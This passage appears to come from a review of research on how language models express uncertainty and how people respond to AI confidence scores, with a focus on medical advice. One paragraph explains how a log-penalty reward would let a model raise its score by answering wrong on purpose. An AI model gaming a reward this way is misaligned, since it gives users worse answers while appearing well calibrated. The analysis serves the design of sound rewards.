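| Confidence score | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low scores meant the AI was more likely to be right | 42% | 69% |

People who saw overconfident scores initially accepted 62% of wrong predictions, but by the end they accepted only 19%. The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people in that group were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

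Li and Steyvers modelled how people converted the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it was right:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, the person takes the score at face value. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, so a person with those values would take a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 65%, and 10% to mean about 29%. After each round, the model adjusts b and w according to how far v was from the result. People who learned to read the reversed scores ended with a negative w, while those who didn't ended with a w near zero and were largely ignoring the scores.

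This is good news for professionals who use one tool daily and find out which of its warnings were right. Patients who ask a chatbot a single question don't get that practice. The experiment also made learning easy, because feedback was immediate and the scores for right and wrong predictions were so different that a perfect observer could have judged 97% of the predictions correctly.

### Can exaggerated confidence help?

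*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that overstating an adviser's confidence can improve people's decisions. Participants answered questions with two options, such as which art period a painting came from, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The "AI" advice was the average response of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. The researchers used data on how people had responded to such advice to calculate how much to exaggerate its confidence.

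Compared with the original advice, exaggerated advice raised British participants' final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for identifying cities. Exaggeration helped because people had been ignoring good advice. For paintings, the advice was right about 90% of the time and people on their own were right 64%, yet in the earlier data they revised their answers only about half the time.

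Exaggeration would probably have had the opposite effect on Kim and colleagues' participants, who already followed most of the wrong answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users, and they advise against using it in practice. They didn't test experts, or whether people would stop trusting an adviser after noticing that it was often too confident.

In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) use this result and others to argue that researchers emphasise calibration scores too much. They reviewed 40 papers on measuring language models' uncertainty and the 22 test sets that at least two of the papers used. By their criteria, none of the test sets involved decisions where a mistake could do harm, and only two contained realistic questions that people would find difficult. They also cite theoretical work showing that calibrated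 confidence isn't always best when a person combines it with their own judgement.

Some evidence also favours showing confidence. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which showing people a system's numerical confidence made them better at classifying sentiment and answering questions. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B, a small model, and were more willing to use its answers when its confidence score was higher. The paper describes this result as preliminary, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of calibration from the effect of showing any score at all.

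These findings support Devic and colleagues' claim that good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions, but they don't justify deliberate miscalibration in a public chatbot. The best amount of exaggeration depends on how accurate the advice is and how much each reader trusts it. A developer who raised confidence to persuade sceptical readers would mislead those who already trust the advice. Calibrated wording is a safer starting point, and developers should then test whether it helps their users.

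### Judging advice by what users do

Devic and colleagues propose comparing three groups: people who get advice along with a measure of its uncertainty, people who get the same advice without that measure, and people who get no advice. The last group is essential because without it, first-person hedges would have looked like a success in Kim and colleagues' study, even though people did at least as well without the AI.

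This comparison is especially important for clinicians, because most of these experiments involved people without specialist knowledge. A doctor may be better able than a layperson to replace a doubtful answer with a good one, but could also dismiss good advice after too many poor warnings. Devic and colleagues give the example of a sepsis tool from the health software company Epic. It performed poorly in hospitals, and doctors and nurses came to trust it so little that they tried to rely on it as little as possible.

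The experiments on hedges and confidence scores changed how sure an answer sounded about a fact, so they can't show how much it matters whether advice says "should" or "could consider". A trial could test this by giving doctors the same patient information and showing some "you should start antibiotics", others "you could consider starting antibiotics", and others no advice. The cases should include right and wrong recommendations in realistic proportions. The researchers should count needless prescriptions separately from untreated infections and weight each by the harm it does. They should also record whether doctors order another test or ask a colleague, since a good hedge may work by prompting these steps.

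## What makes wording follow uncertainty more closely?

A developer who wants a chatbot's wording to reflect its uncertainty can change the prompt, the model's training, the documents the model reads before it answers, or the finished answer.

| What the developer changes | What it requires | Extra work for each answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only the chatbot | Almost none | Hedges that don't match the model's confidence |
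| Training | Access to the model's internal parameters | None, or some extra reasoning | Smaller gains on unfamiliar subjects |
| Retrieved documents | A document collection and a model trained to assess it | Scoring about 20 documents | A low confidence score beside firmly worded advice |
| Finished answer | Questions with known answers | About 20 repeated answers and a rewrite | A hedge that weakens urgent advice |

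### Asking the model to hedge

Changing the prompt is the easiest option, and it can work. Maida and colleagues tried a guideline-oriented prompt, which corrected most of GPT-5.2's badly worded answers.

Prompts have helped much less when a model has to express its own confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked the open model OLMo 2 13B 932 factual questions, such as who directed a film. With an ordinary prompt, it scored 0.52 for faithfulness, the agreement between its wording and its internal confidence. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. In one answer, the model named Woody Allen as a film's director but hedged about whether he was the only one, which didn't show how confident it was in the name.

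GPT-5.2 may have done better because a model can learn a guideline's grades from published text, while no text records how confident a model is in a particular answer.

### Training for the reader's forecasts

A more demanding approach judges a text by what its readers come to believe. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Suppose doctors read AI-written case notes and then estimate the probability of each diagnosis. The model is linguistically calibrated for these doctors if the diagnoses they give a 60% probability prove right 60% of the time, and likewise at other levels. The same notes could fail the test for patients, who might interpret them differently. The definition suits long texts with many claims because the tester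 scores the readers' forecasts and doesn't have to decide what each hedge means.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in four steps:

1. Ask the model for several paragraphs on the same topic.
2. Have a more capable model merge them into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, the summary gives that name about 90% confidence.
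3. Train Llama on these summaries, so that it learns to write such a paragraph in one attempt.
4. Let it write new paragraphs, show each one to a reader who answers a related question with probabilities, and reward Llama according to the reader's forecast.

The reward is:

reward = log f(x, z)_y

Here x is the question, z is the paragraph, y is the right answer, and f(x, z)_y is the probability the reader gives y after reading z. Suppose the question is whether a patient has condition A or condition B, and the right answer is A. If the reader gives A a 60% probability, the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51. If the paragraph favors B so strongly that the reader gives A only 5%, the reward is −3.00.

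Like the Brier score, this reward is a proper scoring rule, so Llama gets the highest average reward by conveying the true probability. Hedging everything lowers its reward. If A is right in 95% of cases, the average reward is −0.20 for conveying 95% and −0.69 for leaving the reader at 50%.

Paying people to read every practice paragraph would have been slow and expensive, so the training used a simulated reader. One model listed the possible answers in a paragraph, and another gave each a probability. The researchers then tested the result on people, whom they told to ignore what they already knew. On trivia questions, these readers had a calibration error of 40 points with a version of Llama trained only for accuracy and 12 points with the linguistically calibrated version. They answered about 60% of the questions correctly with either one. Training on the summaries alone had already cut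 the error to 16 points, so the reward added only a small part of the improvement.

A developer could skip the training and instead summarise eight draft paragraphs for every question. With a simulated reader, this gave an error of 11 points, the same as the trained model's, but each answer needs eight drafts and a second, more capable model.

The human test provides little evidence about words such as "likely", because many of the model's confidence statements were percentages. Real patients and doctors also won't ignore what they know. The trained model sometimes wrote claims too vague to be useful. For example, it listed three possible names for elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, then stated with certainty that a term for them existed. Band and colleagues think less precise claims helped their models score higher for accuracy when writing biographies.

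### Forecasting whether a document will help

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. This can make answers both more accurate and more overconfident. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that giving Llama 3.1 8B a retrieved document with each question raised both its accuracy and its calibration error.

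Their method, CalibRAG, applies the idea of a simulated reader to documents:

1. Retrieve 20 documents.
2. For each one, use a trained forecaster to estimate the probability that a user would reach the right answer with guidance based on that document.
3. Choose the document with the highest probability. If that is below 50%, the system can reword the search and try again.
4. Write guidance from the chosen document and show it to the user with the forecast.

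To train the forecaster, Jang and colleagues had a language model play the user. The model answered each question ten times with guidance from one document, and the forecaster's target was the share of right answers, such as 70% for seven out of ten.

On questions that require combining several facts, CalibRAG had a calibration error of 11 points and answered 42% correctly, compared with 25 points and 39% when GPT-3.5 ranked the documents. The calibration comparison is unfair to GPT-3.5, because the researchers treated its ranking scores as probabilities. But CalibRAG also did better than models trained to state their confidence, including on three sets of medical questions, although its training questions were general.

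CalibRAG's main weakness for advice is that it adds a probability but doesn't change the wording. A patient could read "you should have the injection" beside a score of 55%. The forecaster doesn't grade the evidence either, so a document about one small trial could get a high score if it leads to the expected answer. The setting that Jang and colleagues describe as the user's risk tolerance controls how much the simulated user's answers vary at random, and doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be.

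### Matching hedges to repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues propose faithful uncertainty tuning, in which a model learns from its own answers without an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it, then used a fixed table to add a hedge that matched that share.

Suppose a model diagnoses a rash ten times, answering eczema seven times and ringworm three times. Each eczema answer matches six of the other nine (67%), so it becomes "It is likely that the rash is eczema." Each ringworm answer matches two of the other nine (22%), so it becomes "It is unlikely that the rash is ringworm." Training on all ten teaches the model to hedge without making it answer "eczema" more often than before.

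Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took about 2.5 hours on one high-end chip. OLMo 2 13B's faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. A model that attached a fifty-fifty hedge to every answer would score 0.75, which makes the higher score less impressive. However, the trained model did vary its hedges, calling 34% of its answers "impossible" and 7.5% "very likely".

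Those hedges would be confusing in advice, and sometimes dangerous. When asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, the model named its best guess but said that person was unlikely to be the director. The table also assigns "impossible" to any confidence up to 10%, yet a 5% risk of a heart attack is enough to justify going to hospital. If only one of ten answers about chest pain mentioned a heart attack, none of the other nine would agree with it, and the model would learn to write that a heart attack was impossible.

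Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that if all ten answers are wrong in the same way, the model learns to label the mistake "certain".

### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only right answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

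reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, the reward is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

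Replacing the Brier penalty with a log penalty can let a model score better by being wrong on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score zero. The same is true whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. The log reward that Band and colleagues used avoids this problem because it depends on the probability given to the right answer, not on confidence in whatever answer the model chose.

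Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with some of the supporting passages removed. The calibration error was 3 points with the new reward and 37 points with the conventional one, while accuracy was almost the same (62% and 63%). The new reward also made the model's confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50), which the model could not have achieved by stating its average accuracy every time. Prompting the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only to 34 points.

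The method makes answers longer, at 249 tokens on average instead of 92, because the model reasons about its uncertainty before it states a number. Without that reasoning, it used 113 tokens and its error was 9 points. The method also produces percentages, so a developer who wants hedges has to convert them.

### Rewriting the finished answer

Outside users can't retrain a commercial chatbot, but they can edit what it writes. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, published such a method in May 2026. Its most reliable version works as follows:

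1. Ask the question 20 times, group the answers by meaning, and take one from the largest group.
2. Use that group's share of the answers as the confidence, and correct it using earlier questions with known answers.
3. Look up hedges that convey about the corrected level of confidence.
4. Have a second language model rewrite the answer with the help of these hedges.

The correction in step 2 uses the formula

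logit(p′) = w × logit(p) + b

where p is the original confidence, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). The known answers determine w and b. If w is 0.5 and b is −0.25, an agreement of 90% becomes a confidence of 70%, and the rewritten answer might contain "likely" instead of "almost certainly".

This version reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% across three sets of questions, averaged over five open models. The method did better than telling the model to hedge. When the rewriting model received the corrected confidence but no list of hedges, its wording followed the confidence less closely.

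The same three small language models rated the hedges on the list and judged how confident each answer sounded. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect the models' consistency with their own earlier ratings, although Yeh and colleagues also checked the models' judgments against human ratings. The researchers list the computation needed for 20 answers per question as a limitation.

Editing advice this way could be risky. A rewriting model told to convey 5% confidence might soften the recommendation as well as the diagnosis in "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now." The developer would have to restrict the rewrite to the diagnosis.

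### Two clinical systems

*Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) introduces ConfiDx, a model trained with diagnostic criteria. It identifies cases where a patient's notes don't support a definite diagnosis, and explains why. Experts who used ConfiDx did 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty than experts working alone, and 26% better at explaining it. An explanation is more useful than a general hedge if it leads a doctor to order the missing test. But these figures don't measure whether the doctors went on to choose better treatment.

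Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, calibrated risk scores instead of text. They trained clinical language models to predict outcomes such as death within a week of leaving hospital, then trained small classifiers on top. The classifiers' training included a penalty for confident mistakes and another that pulled each patient's estimated risk towards the rate among patients with similar notes. If 3 of the 20 most similar patients had died, for example, the second penalty would pull the estimate towards 15%.

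CURA reduced the Brier score of one model, BioGPT, from 0.032 to 0.015 for predicting death within a week. But only 0.88% of the patients died in that time, so giving everyone a risk of 0.88% would have scored about 0.009. CURA ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so its poor Brier score suggests that the risk estimates were still badly calibrated.

In four of five tasks, CURA also had the lowest rate of false reassurance, which is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model confidently rated as low-risk. These ratings required a risk below 10% and an uncertainty score below 0.1. Because the uncertainty score is calculated from the risk, the effective cut-off was a risk of about 1.3%. A model could therefore do well by overestimating everyone's risk. In a fairer comparison, each model handled the same share of patients without a doctor, starting with its least uncertain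 predictions. CURA missed fewer deaths than the other methods at most of these shares. All the records came from a single centre, and CURA doesn't write explanations or advice.

### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Two of the training methods have comparable results on familiar and unfamiliar questions. In this table, the usual training rewards only accuracy, and the results for Band and colleagues come from a simulated reader.

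| Method | Questions | Calibration error, usual training | Calibration error, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues | Trivia, as in training | 37 points | 11 points |
| Band and colleagues | Biomedical | 62 points | 34 points |
| Damani and colleagues | Similar to training | 37 points | 3 points |
| Damani and colleagues | Six other sets | 46 points | 21 points |

Both methods still helped with unfamiliar questions, but large errors remained. Forecasts based on the biomedical paragraphs would be off by 34 points on average, which is far too much for most medical decisions. A developer can't assume that a model calibrated on trivia is safe for patients.

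Faithful uncertainty tuning scored almost as well on two other sets of questions, at 0.76 and 0.77, but these were also short factual questions. When Yeh and colleagues fitted their correction on one set of questions and used it on another, the calibration error fell by 30% to 62%. In one case, the correction from the other set worked better than one fitted on the same set, because the other set had a clearer pattern of overconfidence. But this depends on the model being miscalibrated in the same direction on both subjects. If a chatbot is overconfident about trivia but too hesitant about emergencies, a correction fitted on trivia would make it even more hesitant about emergencies.

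### From certainty to recommendations

Most of these methods adjust stated certainty rather than recommendation strength. Band and colleagues considered rewarding a model for how its readers' decisions turned out, which would come closer to testing its advice, but found real-world results too hard to obtain. They rewarded good forecasts instead, leaving readers to weigh the consequences themselves.

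None of the researchers above trained or scored their systems based on how much harm different mistakes would do. CURA's safety tests used fixed cut-offs that weren't based on the harm from a missed death or a needless review.

In *Task-Aware Calibration*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) test a method that samples many answers, sorts them into a short list of options, corrects the probabilities using past cases, and picks the option with the lowest expected loss. They prove that with a perfect correction, no other rule based only on the model's probabilities has a lower average loss. In some of their tests, the model had to answer or abstain, and the loss depended on the user's tolerance for risk.

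In a medical version, suppose a chatbot answers a question about chest pain 20 times and gives indigestion as the cause every time, so its own estimate of the risk of a heart attack is zero. In past cases with such unanimous answers, however, 2% of people were having one. If a missed heart attack is 99 times as bad as a needless hospital visit, the decision threshold is 1%, so the system should send the patient to hospital.

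This would determine which action to recommend, but not how strongly to word the recommendation, which also depends on whether better information could reverse the choice. In this example, the chatbot would be justified in writing "you should go" only if the developer had enough past cases to tell a 2% risk from the 1% threshold.
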